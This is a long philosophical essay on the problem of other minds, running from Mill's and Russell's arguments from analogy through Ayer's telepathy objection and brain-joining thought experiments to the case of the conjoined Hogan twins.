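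Reid thought that, apart from natural conviction, the best reason for believing in other minds is that what other people say and do is evidence of a mind with abilities like our own. He added that the same reasoning, applied to nature, leads to God. But he did not think that anyone's belief in other minds rested on this argument.

### Mill on matter

In *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), John Stuart Mill defended the tradition that Reid had attacked. Hamilton, the leading Scottish philosopher of the previous generation, had edited Reid's works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill held that people know every truth either directly, through consciousness, or by inference from truths they know directly. That ruled out Reid's principles about bodies and other people, so Mill had to show that someone who starts with only his own consciousness can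 avoid solipsism.

Mill began with what a physical object is to the person who knows it. An orange is yellow because it gives us a certain sensation of colour, soft because it yields to a slight effort, and sweet because it produces a particular pleasure when we eat it. If we cut it open to find out what it is really like, we get more sensations. Mill thought philosophers largely agreed up to this point but disagreed about what to add. Many added an unknowable "thing in itself" that causes the sensations. Others, following Berkeley or David Hume, added nothing.

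Adding nothing to our sensations seems to leave out most of the world, since at any moment nobody is looking at most of it. Mill replied by appealing to possible sensations, which a person isn't having now but would have under certain conditions. Suppose Ben is in the kitchen and believes there is a bed upstairs. On Mill's account, he believes that if he went upstairs he would see a certain shape, and that if he lay down he would feel something soft. Mill described these possibilities as "conditional certainties" (quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005), which distinguishes them from vague possibilities that experience gives us no ground to count on.

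Such possibilities come in groups, since whoever would see the bed would also feel it. They last while the sensations come and go. People give the group a name, and because it has a separate name they come to think that it is a separate thing lying behind the sensations. Mill defined matter as the permanent possibility of sensation, and he said that he believed in matter in this sense.

Mill's example was Calcutta, which he believed existed although he had never perceived it, and would go on existing if all its inhabitants left or died. By this he meant that anyone who arrived on the bank of the river there would have the sensations that lead people to say that Calcutta exists. Berkeley relied on God's perception to keep unobserved things in existence. Mill did not need it, but he had nothing to put in its place. A believer in physical objects can say that Ben would see a bed if he went upstairs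 because the bed is there. For Mill, the fact that Ben would see it has no further explanation.

### Mill on other people

Mill takes up Reid's challenge to show how the walking and speaking figures he sees and hears could be more than his own sensations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he gives two grounds for thinking that they have feelings. They have bodies like his, and he knows from his own case that feelings depend on having a body. They also behave as he does, and he knows from his own case that feelings cause such behaviour.

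Mill described a chain with three links, in which a change in the body causes a feeling and the feeling causes an outward act. A person observes all three in his own case. If Ben scalds his hand, it hurts and he winces. When Anna scalds hers, Ben observes the scald and the wince but not what comes between them. He finds that scalds lead to winces as regularly in her case as in his. He knows that pain connects the two in his own case, so either pain also connects them in Anna or something else does. Supposing that she feels pain lets him explain both cases by one rule, which he has observed in himself, whereas supposing that she is an automaton requires a second rule, of which he has no example.

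Having evidence at both ends of the chain makes the argument stronger than one that relies on behaviour alone. A mechanical doll could wince, but it would lack the living hand. Mill classed analogy as a weaker kind of inductive evidence, which supplies a hypothesis for further observations to confirm. Ben supposes that Anna's hand hurts, so he expects her to run it under the tap, pick up the next cup carefully and mention the accident tomorrow. She does all three, which helps confirm his hypothesis. Later critics objected that the argument generalises from a single case and that nobody could check its conclusion.

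Another weakness is the claim that in Ben's own case the scald could not lead to the wince without the pain. People who touch a hot pan often pull away before it hurts, so even in the one case where Ben can observe every link, some behaviour occurs without the pain that is supposed to produce it. This matters little for complicated behaviour, such as asking for ice and explaining why, which Ben has never produced without some thought or feeling. But analogy supports some attributions of feeling much better than others, and those based on a reflex wince, the standard example, are among the less well supported.

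### Why Mill reduced matter and inferred minds

Mill's two accounts look inconsistent at first. If Ben may not infer a hidden object behind his sensations of a table, it is hard to see why he may infer a hidden feeling behind his sensations of Anna. Mill could have treated her pain as he treated the bed upstairs, as a permanent possibility of *Ben's* sensations, such as seeing a grimace if he looked or hearing a cry if he touched her hand.

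He had a good reason for not doing so. Induction extends a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones. Ben has often observed a feeling followed by an act, so he has a pattern to extend to Anna. But nobody has ever observed a piece of matter, as something distinct from every sensation, followed by a sensation, so there is no pattern to extend.

The two reductions also differ in what Ben would lose by accepting them. If he accepts Mill's analysis of the bed, he still expects to find it upstairs, sleep in it and have to pay for it. Arguably he has lost only a theory about what lies behind it. If he accepted the parallel analysis of Anna's pain, he would be left with her grimaces and cries, and the pain he was worried about would be left out. He believed that she feels something, and facts about what he would see and hear cannot amount to that. Mill noted that nothing in his account of matter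 prevents anyone from believing in other series of feelings, as real as his own.

This reverses the order of Russell's 1912 argument, where doubt about bodies makes minds even more doubtful. Mill infers minds directly, and he thinks inferring matter, understood as something behind the sensations, is neither necessary nor possible.

Mill's analogy starts from the premise "They have bodies like mine", which is awkward for him because, on his theory, Anna's body is a group of possible sensations. If these are Ben's possible sensations, then a fact about what Ben would see and feel is the condition of Anna's pain. Mill thought of causes as whatever regularly comes before their effects, so he could accept this, odd as it sounds. He also held that people think of objects as external largely because the same possibilities are open to everyone, while each person's actual sensations are private. But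 Ben can rely on that only after he has established that someone else exists.

Mill can avoid circularity if he takes the steps in the right order. Ben starts with groups of his own possible sensations, infers from some of them that other people have feelings, and then recognises that the same possibilities exist for them too. But this makes a *shared* physical world depend on other minds, and therefore on the argument from analogy. If that argument fails, Ben still has his possible sensations of a table, but he cannot infer that there is a table he and Anna both see.

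Mill also tried to analyse the mind itself, as a series of feelings together with possibilities of feeling. But memory and expectation seem to require a series that is aware of itself as a series, and he admitted that he could not explain this. Alan Ryan, introducing *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy* (1979), calls this analysis of personal identity "confessedly abortive". So when Ben infers Anna's mind, he infers a second series of feelings, held together by something Mill could not explain even in Ben's own case.

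### Russell in 1912: the simplest hypothesis

In 1912 Russell accepted an inference that Mill had rejected, from sensations to physical objects distinct from them. The obvious argument for such objects is that people agree. Ten people round a dinner table see a tablecloth from different angles, so their sense-data differ slightly. It seems absurd to deny that they all see the same cloth, and if they do, the cloth can't be part of any one person's experience.

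Russell thought that we cannot use this argument to prove the external world. Suppose Ben wonders whether the table is real and asks Anna whether she sees it, and she says yes. He now has a sound and the sight of moving lips, which are his own sense-data. They are evidence of what Anna sees only if they come from a person who exists independently of him, but he was asking whether anything does. Asking the other eight guests would not help, since each reply would give him only more sense-data.

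Testimony is still good evidence for someone who already accepts that there is an external world. Ben can learn from Anna that the table is veneer, or that it was still there after he left. Relying on other people's reports is circular only when he uses them to establish that anything exists outside his own experience. The most natural reason for believing in a public world is therefore unavailable to someone who doubts that there is one.

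This left Russell with what one person could find in his own experience. He accepted that one can suppose without contradiction that the world consists only of oneself and one's thoughts and sensations, but argued that this supposition is more complicated than its rival. If a cat appears in one corner of the room and later in another, we naturally suppose that it crossed the space between. But if the cat is only a set of sense-data, it was never anywhere that Ben did not see it, so it must have stopped existing and then reappeared in a new place. If nobody sees the cat between meals, Ben can understand from his own experience of going without food why it is hungry later, but a cat that did not exist in the meantime would have no reason to be hungry.

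Russell went further, arguing that a cat consisting only of patches of colour cannot be hungry, because patches of colour do not feel hunger and the only hunger Ben can have among his sense-data is his own. He thought the difficulty was much greater with human beings. When someone speaks, it is very hard to suppose that the sounds don't express a thought, as we know they would if we made them ourselves.

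Russell used these examples to show that physical objects are the simplest explanation of sense-data, but the examples also involve minds. Supposing that the cat exists while nobody sees it is simpler partly because this explains its hunger. The last remark, about speech, is a brief version of Mill's analogy. The case for bodies outside experience thus rests partly on the case for minds. Someone who doubted that cats feel anything could still use the argument about the cat's path across the room, but not the one about its appetite.

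The argument also works better against the idea that sense-data simply occur, with no source, than against Berkeley's God or Descartes's demon. If sense-data have no source, nothing connects the cat's appearances. God or the demon, however, could produce the same orderly appearances by planning the cat's whole route in advance. The believer in real cats has to reply that such a plan unnecessarily duplicates the real cat. Russell did not think people acquire their belief in an external world through this argument. He said they find the belief in themselves as soon as they begin to reflect, and that since it makes experience simpler and does not lead to difficulties, there is no good reason to reject it. This puts him much closer to Reid than his starting point suggests.

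### Russell in 1948: structure and the postulate of analogy

By the time he wrote *Human Knowledge* (1948), Russell thought that we learn much less about physical objects from science than we seem to. He based this on how perception works. Light leaves the tablecloth, enters Ben's eye and sets off a chain of events in his nerves that ends in an experience of white. If two parts of the cloth look different to him, then something about their causes probably differs too, since the same cause in the same circumstances should have the same effect. So Ben can infer that the pattern among his experiences corresponds to a pattern among their causes. But this reasoning doesn't entitle him to suppose that the causes are white, or like anything he has ever experienced.

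Russell thought that physics gives us knowledge of the physical world's structure but not of its qualities. Similarly, someone who has never heard a note could learn from a musical score which notes are higher, which are longer and how they follow one another, without knowing how the tune sounds. At the start of his chapter on other minds, in a passage Eilan quotes, Russell says that the principles he has given so far provide some knowledge of the world's structure in space and time, but leave us "completely agnostic as regards its qualitative character". Philosophers still debate versions of this view.

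People believe that their friends' thoughts and feelings are qualitatively much like their own. They would not be satisfied to learn only that something in a friend has a certain structure and causes sensations in them. Russell remarked that a philosopher might pretend to know no more than that, but when he gets cross with his wife, he clearly doesn't regard her as a mere arrangement in space and time. Russell judged such scepticism "professional rather than sincere".

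If we do know this, the principles that support physics cannot fully explain how. Russell held that all scientific inference relies on general postulates, which make some conclusions probable without guaranteeing them. According to one postulate, when similar patterns appear at many places around a centre, they probably all originate in an event with the same structure at the centre. If several people around a table have visual experiences with matching patterns, this supports a common source with a corresponding pattern. But it does not show what the source is like in itself, and we could not learn the quality of Anna's pain from any number of such inferences.

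For that Russell added a postulate of analogy. If, whenever we can observe both of two kinds of event, we have reason to think that one causes the other, then when we observe one and can't tell whether the other occurred, it probably did. Ben can observe both his own pains and his own cries, and he has reason to think that the pains cause the cries. When Anna cries out, he can observe only the cry. By the postulate, she is probably in pain. Because the inference extends a connection that Ben knows from his own experience, it concerns a pain like his own and not merely something with the right causes and effects.

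The postulate also applies to physical things. Ben reasons in the same way when he sees ice on a pond and concludes that it would feel cold, although he hasn't touched it. He could touch the ice but could not feel Anna's pain, yet the postulate makes no exception for events that he could not observe. Someone who thinks the gap to other minds is special will ask why it makes none. The reply from those who think the gaps are alike will be that physicists, too, draw conclusions about events that nobody could observe. Russell's own position partly supports each side. He placed both inferences in one theory of probable reasoning, but he held that belief in other minds needs a postulate that physics can do without, because knowledge of structure is enough for physics.

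Russell did not claim to derive any of the postulates from experience, because every attempt to learn from experience already relies on some of them. He thought they begin as habits of expectation, which people share with other animals, and that we accept them because we cannot do without the inferences they support. Reid had defended belief in other people on rather similar grounds, but he accepted without proof that his friend was alive and thinking, whereas Russell accepted only a general rule of inference that made his friend's existence highly probable.

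### Why philosophers doubt matter and not minds

On these accounts, belief in other people is no better supported than belief in tables, and perhaps less well. Yet C. D. Broad observed in 1925, in a passage Eilan quotes, that many philosophers had wanted to deny the reality of matter and felt proud when they thought they had succeeded, but hardly anyone had admitted to being a solipsist. Philosophers instead accuse one another of being committed to solipsism. Eilan mentions one exception, Russell, who once declared himself a solipsist and then reportedly received a letter from a woman who agreed with him and found it odd that not everyone did.

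Broad considered whether the evidence for other minds might be more cogent than the evidence for matter, or the instinctive belief in them stronger, and accepted neither explanation. He thought the real reason was that strong emotions are bound up with the belief in other minds and none with the belief in matter. A philosopher with no hope of an audience, he said, would be in so tragic a position that the mind shrinks from contemplating it. He nevertheless recommended stifling these emotions and following the argument, and gave a complicated version of the argument from analogy.

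Emotion surely accounts for part of the contrast, but Berkeley and Mill also had reasons for giving up matter that did not extend to minds. Berkeley found unperceived matter contradictory, and Mill thought that what people say about tables could be restated as claims about possible sensations. No similar restatement works for Anna's pain. A philosopher can therefore deny matter, as these two understood it, and keep the beliefs he relies on when he buys a table. But someone who denied that Anna feels anything would have to give up the beliefs he acts on when he comforts her, and would have nothing to replace them.

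Eilan objects to the instruction to stifle emotion. She points out that Russell and Broad both used our feelings towards other people to explain why we are so convinced that they exist, but left those feelings out of their account of how we know it. Her objection works only if being angry with someone, or talking to them, can give us a reason to believe they exist as well as a motive. Broad assumed that it could not. He was right that the feeling alone is no evidence, but when one argues with one's wife she also answers back, and that is evidence whatever one feels.

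### Probable by different principles

Mill, Broad and Russell all came to hold that the argument from analogy makes the existence of other minds probable, but they disagreed about bodies. Berkeley and Mill thought that bodies consisted of actual and possible experience, so only other minds had to be inferred. Russell thought that both bodies and other minds lay beyond experience, and he used a different principle to infer each. He first justified belief in physical objects on the ground that it gives a simpler account of experience, and later by a set of postulates about causes and their structure. For other minds, he assumed that what a person finds connected in his own case is also connected in other people's.

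That difference in principle doesn't by itself make one conclusion less certain than the other. An inference by analogy can be strong, and an inference to the simplest explanation can be weak if a rival explanation is nearly as simple. But an objection to one kind of inference may not apply to the other. A proof that simplicity is no guide to truth would damage Russell's case for the table but not Mill's case for Anna's pain, which relies on extending an observed connection. Someone who rejects reasoning from one's own case loses Mill's reason for thinking that Anna feels pain, but can still accept Russell's case for the existence of her body, her nerves and the sounds she makes.

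## Whether observing another person's experience would help

Mill and Russell both let Ben infer Anna's pain, which he could never find in his own experience, from what he does find there. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer objected to this kind of inference in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), holding that an argument from analogy can support a conclusion only about something that could conceivably appear in the reasoner's own experience. Tables and trees meet this condition. If Anna's pain can't, then the gap between Ben and her pain seems to differ in kind from the gap between Ben and the table.

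### Ayer's limit on analogy

Ayer gave an example of a good analogy. Suppose flowers grow at a certain altitude on every mountain in a range that anyone has climbed, and one unclimbed mountain looks just like the others. Flowers probably grow there too, even if no one ever goes to look. Ayer accepted this conclusion because it amounts to a claim about what a climber would see.

On Ayer's view, Ben can't make a similar climb to Anna's pain, because no experience can belong to two people. Ayer defined two experiences as belonging to the same self if they contain bodily sensations of the same body, and he took it to be logically impossible for one bodily sensation to belong to two bodies. It follows that if experience *a* belongs to the same self as *b*, and *b* to the same self as *c*, then *a* belongs to the same self as *c*. If Ben and Anna shared a pain, all of Ben's experiences and all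 of Anna's would belong to the same self as that pain, so Ben and Anna would be a single person.

Combined with the rule about analogy, this implies that Ben's evidence could not make Anna's pain even slightly probable. Ayer did not accept that result. He thought people obviously have good reason to believe that other people exist, so he concluded that others' experiences must be observable, and he redefined them to make them so. On this definition, when Ben says that Anna is in pain, he is talking about how her body behaves and how it would behave if he tested it. Anything that would pass every conceivable test for consciousness is conscious by definition, which rules out zombies. Ayer therefore held in 1936 that the two beliefs are alike, and that he had as good a reason to believe in other people as in material things.

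Few people could accept the redefinition, and Ayer soon gave it up. He had applied it only to other people's pains and let "I am in pain" report a feeling. On this account, Anna reports a feeling when she says that her hand hurts, and Ben reports her behaviour when he says that it hurts. This implies that Ben can't agree with her or contradict her, although he plainly can. According to Thomas Uebel's *A Logical Positivist's Progress*, Ayer credited this objection to his student Martin Shearn.

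Without the redefinition, Ayer had to give up either the rule about analogy or the claim that nobody could have another person's experience. Uebel traces his changes of mind. In 1940 he gave up the claim about experience, arguing that nothing in an experience itself makes it part of one person's history and not another's, so a pain that is in fact Anna's might have been Ben's. In 1946 he took this back. He could imagine circumstances in which people would find it convenient to say that two of them had the same experience, but he held that, as people actually use the words, this is necessarily false. In a symposium the same year he changed sides again and called other people's experiences only "practically impenetrable" (quoted in a 2003 handout from an MIT course on other minds). In his last paper he wrote that he had still not found a solution that entirely satisfied him.

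### Telepathy and the telephone

Ayer gave the best-known statement of the contrast in 1953. Philosophers often compared other minds with the past, since Ben can't observe the Battle of Hastings any more than he can observe Anna's pain, and hardly anyone concludes that he knows nothing about the battle. Ayer replied that a person misses a past event because of an accident of position in time, whereas "it is not an accident that one is not someone else" (quoted by Avramides in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Ben could have watched the battle if he had lived in 1066, but there is no time or place at which he could have had Anna's pain and still been Ben.

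Ayer argued that even with telepathy, we would have to infer another person's pain. Suppose that whenever Anna hurts herself, Ben comes to feel what she feels. The pain Ben feels would be his own, so he would still have to infer that Anna is in pain. Ayer wrote, "In this respect telepathy is no better than the telephone." If Anna rings to say that she has scalded her hand, Ben has to infer her pain from the voice he hears.

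Encyclopedia.com's *Other Minds* adds that Ben would need some reason to take his sudden pains as signs of Anna's. His reason would have to include that they generally match her winces and what she tells him. Ben can therefore trust telepathy only because it agrees with the inference from behaviour that it was supposed to check. Telepathy could still correct that inference in detail, for example by revealing a headache that Anna was hiding and later admitted to. Similarly, people first trusted thermometers because they agreed with the sense of hot and cold, and later used them to correct it. But telepathy could not settle whether Anna feels anything at all, because if her behaviour is no evidence of feeling, then agreement with her behaviour isn't either.

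Hyslop, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows that Ben might one day observe Anna's mental states, and even be "plugged in" to them. Ben would then know directly that he is experiencing a pain, but not that anyone else is experiencing it. To solve the problem, he would have to experience the pain *as* Anna's, as if it came with a label guaranteeing whose it was. Hyslop thinks no one can ever do this.

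John Wisdom, who took part in the 1946 symposium with Ayer, compared the argument from analogy to seeing lights behind the blinds across the street, hearing the clatter of cups and concluding that the neighbours are having tea. Someone who had never left his own house would have weak grounds for this conclusion, but he would at least know what it would be like to stand in the neighbours' sitting room. Wisdom thought we don't know what it would be like to observe the soul that inhabits another body.

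Wisdom also noticed that "we cannot know the mind of another" has two readings. It may state the fact that human beings aren't telepaths, or a tautology like "any pain I feel is my pain". "We can't look into the future" can likewise mean either that there are no crystal balls or that whatever we see exists when we see it. The tautology about minds would remain true even if people became telepaths. According to the MIT handout, though, it is much less plausible for beliefs. If Ben and Anna both think the train is late, there is no clear sense in which he can't have her belief. The telepathy argument therefore applies mainly to sensations and feelings, and much less to other mental states.

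### Whether a conclusion needs to be checkable

Even if Ayer and Hyslop are right that Ben could never check directly whether Anna is in pain, he may still have good reason to believe she is. To conclude that he has none, we would need Ayer's rule or something like it. Hyslop reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that many philosophers, including Gilbert Ryle, thought the impossibility of checking was decisive against the argument from analogy. Hyslop disagrees, relying partly on a 1972 paper he wrote with Frank Jackson.

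Hyslop first replies that scientists regularly accept hypotheses that nobody can in practice check directly. Although the obstacle is logical in Anna's case and only practical in theirs, he sees no reason why this should affect how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Ryle also demands a correlation that has independent support, and Hyslop answers that Ben has one, between his own feelings and behaviour.

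Some critics then said that an indirect argument is acceptable only if a direct check is possible. Carl Wellman answered that the possibility of getting more evidence can't change how strong the existing evidence is. Hyslop and Jackson added that anyone who could directly verify a conclusion could also directly refute it, so the possibility of a check counts equally for and against the conclusion.

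An example with invented numbers shows why they are right. Suppose Ben is 90 per cent confident that flowers grow on the unclimbed mountain. If he went to look, he would expect a 9 in 10 chance of seeing flowers, which would make him certain, and a 1 in 10 chance of finding bare rock, which would reduce his confidence to zero. His expected confidence after looking is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as before. So being able to climb the mountain gives him no reason to be more confident that it has flowers than he would be if it were impossible to climb.

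As Ratnakīrti stressed, however, Ben has already seen the fires behind other columns of smoke, but he has never confirmed the pain behind anyone's wince but his own. Encyclopedia.com's *Other Minds* reports a defence of the inference, in which Ben imagines other people reasoning about *him*. If Anna saw him wince and inferred that he was in pain, she would usually be right, and he can verify that as often as he likes. He can test the method only when it is applied to himself, but every method has cases that its user can't test. Ben can't directly check a change of colour that took place where he couldn't see it, and this is no objection to inferring such changes from the ones he has seen.

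This defence answers the charge that the method is untestable, but Ben's tests cover a narrow range. He has seen leaves change colour in many gardens and many autumns, so he has some reason to think that an unseen leaf is like the others. All his tests of winces come from one person, and he wants to know whether that person is typical. This is the old complaint that the analogy generalises from a single case. It may be serious, but it concerns how much support Ben has, and would remain even if he could check.

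Anna herself can check whether her hand hurts, so Ayer's rule can be kept only if a conclusion must be checkable by everyone, or at least by more than one person. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Other Minds*, nobody has clearly shown why this stronger requirement should hold.

Some of those who accepted the rule tried to show that Ben passes it. Encyclopedia.com's *Other Minds* explains the argument with an airman called Robinson. Ben could not have been Robinson, but he could have been the man flying Robinson's aircraft. Applied to Anna, it runs as follows:

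1. The person sitting in that chair is in pain.
2. Anna is the person sitting in that chair.
3. So Anna is in pain.

Ben could have been sitting in the chair, so he could conceivably have checked the first statement. He can check the second by looking. The third follows from the other two, so it would be odd if he could understand them but not the third.

The argument may help to explain how Ben can understand talk about Anna's pain, but it doesn't give him a way to check whether she is in pain. If he had climbed the mountain, he would have seen the flowers that are growing there now. If he had sat in Anna's chair, the coffee would have scalded his hand instead of hers, and the pain he wanted to find out about would never have occurred.

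### Three things that observing a pain could mean

Philosophers on both sides speak of observing another person's qualia, the felt qualities of experience, as though the meaning were clear. It could mean that Ben has a pain of his own that feels just like Anna's. It could mean that only one pain occurs and both of them feel it. Or it could mean that he perceives her pain as he perceives a tree, without feeling it himself.

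| | What Ben would gain | What he would still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Having a pain of the same kind | He would know how such a pain feels. | Anna has a pain at all, and it feels like his. |
| Sharing one pain | He would feel the very pain that she feels. | She feels it too. |
| Perceiving her pain | He would see, by some new sense, that she is in pain. | Nothing more than he has to infer about a tree, except perhaps how her pain feels. |

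Ben can already have a pain of the same kind by scalding his own hand. With telepathy, he would also know when to expect one. In *Mindmelding*, Hirstein describes a more literal arrangement, in which signals from one person's optic nerves go to another person's visual system. Hirstein says that if Ben received Anna's signals this way, he would literally see things through her eyes. Her eyes would then work like cameras for him, showing him what was in front of her. But his own brain would produce the experience, so he would not learn how red looks to her, or whether she has any visual experience at all.

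Sharing another person's pain would help more than observing it. If Anna's pain and Ben's pain are a single event, Ben no longer needs to wonder whether hers feels like his. But he would need to know that the pain is shared, and he couldn't learn that from how it feels, because a pain that only he had could feel exactly the same.

Feeling a pain in Anna's hand wouldn't help Ben much in finding out whether she is in pain. Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished the claim that people don't as a rule have pains in one another's teeth, which he treated as a matter of experience, from the claim that I can't feel another person's pain. Ben could conceivably feel a pain in Anna's hand if nerves ran from it to his brain. He would have good evidence about the nerves, but Anna might be under anaesthetic and feel nothing.

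To perceive a pain, Ben would need a sense that responds to pain in other people and presents it as theirs. Suppose that he sees a glow around anyone who is suffering, as he sees the colour of a leaf. The glow could mislead him, since a sceptic could suppose that Anna glows and feels nothing, just as the sceptic could suppose that Ben sees a tree where there is none. Of the three cases, only this one would put Ben in the same position with respect to Anna's pain as he is in with respect to the tree, and it comes closest to the labelled experience that Hyslop asks for. Some philosophers hold that we already have such a sense when we see anger in a face. Dharmakīrti's view of meditators implies that nobody could have it.

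Even with such a sense, Ben would learn that the pain is Anna's but not what it is like, because seeing a glow doesn't hurt. If he felt a pain himself, he would learn what that pain is like, but not that it is hers. He could suppose that what glows in Anna feels like what he feels when he is scalded, but that would again be an analogy from his own case.

### Seeing a tree is also one's own experience

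The obvious reply to the telepathy argument is that it proves too much. In its simplest form, the argument is that if Ben observed Anna's pain, the observation would be an experience of his own, so he would be no closer to hers. But when he looks at a tree, his seeing it is also an experience of his own, so by the same reasoning he is no closer to the tree. Anyone who thinks that people observe trees has to find a mistake in the argument.

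The philosopher Godfrey Vesey made a related point to Ayer in an Open University film about other minds. Ayer had said that once we separate behaviour from feeling, we can always ask what right we have to infer one from the other. Vesey answered that we can also separate something's looking blue from its being blue, and since the first doesn't entail the second, the same problem arises for physical objects. Ayer agreed that the sceptical problems are genuine in every case, but did not think they were quite the same.

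The simple argument confuses an experience with what it is an experience of. When Ben sees a tree, the seeing belongs to him, but it doesn't follow that the tree does. Likewise, if he had a sense for other people's pains and perceived Anna's, the perceiving would be his but the pain would still be hers.

Ayer had rejected this distinction in 1936. He thought that nobody could observe an act of sensing separately from its content, and that philosophers believed in such acts only because "see" and "feel" are transitive verbs. He also thought, much as Mill did, that talk about trees can be translated into talk about actual and possible experiences. Ben can therefore have in his own experience everything a tree is made of, but not what Anna's mind is made of. The contrast between trees and minds is very sharp on this theory because it defines trees in terms of experiences Ben can have. Someone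 who thinks that a tree is more than a set of possible experiences can't draw the same contrast. For him the tree and the pain both lie outside Ben's experience, so he has to look for some other difference between them.

A pain, unlike a tree, has to be somebody's, because a pain that nobody felt would not be a pain. Suppose Ben tries to find out whether Anna is in pain by feeling her pain himself. If he feels a pain, that is enough to make it his, and whether it is also Anna's is a further question. So feeling it doesn't tell him whether Anna is in pain. The problem doesn't arise for trees, because they aren't experiences and we get to know them by looking at them.

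The two cases also differ in who has the best access. Ben and Anna can both walk round the tree and touch its bark, and if Anna sees a branch that Ben misses, he can stand where she stood. Any advantage one person has in observing the tree is accidental. The person who feels a pain also has an advantage over everyone else in observing it, but if Ayer was right, that advantage is necessary.

This looks like a real difference in kind, but it is narrower than the one Ayer's rule would have given. It concerns the best access anyone could have to a tree or a pain, and given Hyslop and Jackson's reply, it doesn't show that Ben's evidence for Anna's pain is weak. It also matters only to someone who accepts perception as a way of checking. If Ben is worried that he may be a brain in a vat, walking round the tree won't help him rule that out.

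### Could the barrier be only contingent?

Michael Sollberger argued in 2017 that the asymmetry between knowing one's own mind and knowing another's is not conceptually necessary. He thought philosophers had treated it as necessary because they assumed that knowing someone else's mind in the way one knows one's own makes no sense. He held that it is at best a contingent fact that creatures like us can't do this, and that there is no obvious contradiction in introspecting another person's mind.

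Sollberger wanted to help the argument from analogy. If Ben could conceivably introspect Anna's pain, then her pain is more like the flowers on the unclimbed mountain, and the argument would pass even Ayer's test. Quassim Cassam, in *What asymmetry?*, also challenges the asymmetry, which he thinks the standard accounts exaggerate. He examines how far knowledge of one's own mind, like knowledge of other minds, rests on inference. If Ben sometimes infers from his own behavior that he is jealous, he is to that extent in the same position with his own jealousy as with Anna's.

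The two arguments work best for different mental states. Cassam's is plausible for jealousy but less so for the pain of a scalded hand, since nobody works out from his own behaviour that his hand hurts. Sollberger's does apply to pains, but to assess it we need to distinguish the claim that Ben could introspect a pain that is in fact Anna's from the claim that he could introspect *that* it is Anna's. Hyslop could accept the first claim and deny the second.

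Proposals for joining brains make the first claim more concrete. In the 1990s the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein imagined a colour-blind scientist who knows all about how other people's brains process colour but has never seen red. Nobody can convey red to him in words. They suggested running a cable of nerve fibres from the colour area of a normal brain to the same area of his, so that he receives the signals without language. They concluded that the barrier between one person's qualia and another's is a problem of translation, not a logical one.

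The scientist might well see red for the first time. But his own colour area would be producing the experience, so at best it would be the same kind of experience as the donor's. He would still have to infer from the similarity of their brains whether red looks the same to the donor.

In *Mindmelding*, Hirstein went further and imagined pulling one person's temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, slightly away from the rest, with all their connections stretched but intact. Each bundle of fibres would then be given a branch running to the matching place in a second person's prefrontal lobes. Connections between the thalamus and the cortex would also have to be added, because the brain seems to need them to bind its activity into one experience. The second person could then experience the first person's conscious representations while both brains went on working. Writing for Oxford University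 Press, Hirstein said he believed two people could share a single conscious state this way.

Suppose surgeons joined Anna's temporal lobes to Ben's prefrontal lobes, and Ben then vividly experienced coffee scalding a hand. A sceptic could still say that Anna is a zombie, and that her temporal lobes produced no experience until they were connected to Ben's brain. Ben couldn't rule this out by attending to the experience, since it would feel the same to him if Anna had never felt anything.

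The operation would, however, make the sceptic's position harder to defend. Before it, he could say that Ben's brain was special and that no other human brain produced experience. Afterwards, he would have to admit that tissue from another brain helps produce experience as soon as Ben is attached to it, and explain why it produced none before. The operation would therefore give Ben some new evidence, more than Ayer's comparison with the telephone suggests.

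Brains can also be joined too completely for one person to observe another's experience. *When Two Become One*, a study of the ethics of linking brains, defines a mind merger as the combination of several originally distinct minds into one unified mind. If Ben and Anna merged completely, one subject would feel the scald, and nobody would know another's mind. If the connection were too thin, each would have only his or her own experiences, some of them caused by the other. For one person to feel a pain that also belongs to someone else, their minds must overlap only in part. Ayer's proof was meant to show that this is impossible.

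### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head, may already have done something like observing each other's experience. The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* describes their anatomy as unique in the recorded scientific literature. Brain images show what looks like a thin line between their two brains. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane of British Columbia Children's Hospital, called it a thalamic bridge because he believes it links one girl's thalamus to her sister's. The thalamus relays most sensory information to the rest of the brain, and the girls' doctors thought it entirely possible that what one girl senses could reach the other.

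Several kinds of evidence suggest that one pair of conjoined twins share experiences. The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self* reports that, before the babies left hospital, their parents noticed that one stopped crying when the other was given a pacifier. The Mary Sue's *Can Conjoined Twins with Shared Brain Share Thoughts?* quotes a scientist who tested the twins and concluded that each girl's brain was recording signals from her sister's visual field, so each might see what was in front of the other. Their grandmother believes that they also share thoughts.

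The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor put it more strongly in a conversation with the neuroscientist Christof Koch (Mind Matters, 2025). He said that the twins see through each other's eyes, feel touches on each other's skin and share many emotions, but have quite different personalities and, as far as he knew, separate intellects. He was defending a theory that the intellect is immaterial, and he needed the division between shared and separate to fall exactly there. He also stated as fact the sharing of senses that the scientist who ran the tests had only called possible.

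The scans are good evidence of a physical link, and the visual tests suggest that signals cross it. Neither settles whether signals from Krista's eyes give Tatiana a visual experience, since brains process a great deal that people never notice. The pacifier is even less conclusive. Tatiana might have felt something in her mouth, or she might simply have become calmer because her sister did. The Walrus describes the bridge as carrying blood as well as brain activity, so a soothing effect could also have reached Tatiana through the blood.

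Even if Tatiana does have an experience when someone touches Krista, no test has shown whether the twins share one experience or have one each. Similarly, asking two people in a kitchen what they are listening to wouldn't reveal whether they have one radio or two tuned to the same station. In *A case of shared consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Tom Cochrane accepts that practical empirical methods can't tell us directly whether the twins share experiences. He argues that they most likely do, because of where in the brain the content of an experience is processed. Roughly, if a touch is processed in one limited region, and both twins are connected to that region in the right way, there is one event there and both of them feel it. This argument depends on the theory that experiences are local in this sense. If an experience depends on what the whole brain does with a signal, the twins have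 two experiences, since most of their brains are separate.

Cochrane's conclusion requires that consciousness can be partly unified. Krista's touch would occur together with both her own thoughts and Tatiana's, although the two girls' thoughts would not occur together with each other. Ayer ruled this out when he argued that two selves can't have any experiences in common. His proof assumed that no bodily sensation could belong to two bodies. That seems safe for Ben and Anna, but it can hardly be taken for granted for Krista and Tatiana, whose sensory pathways are joined.

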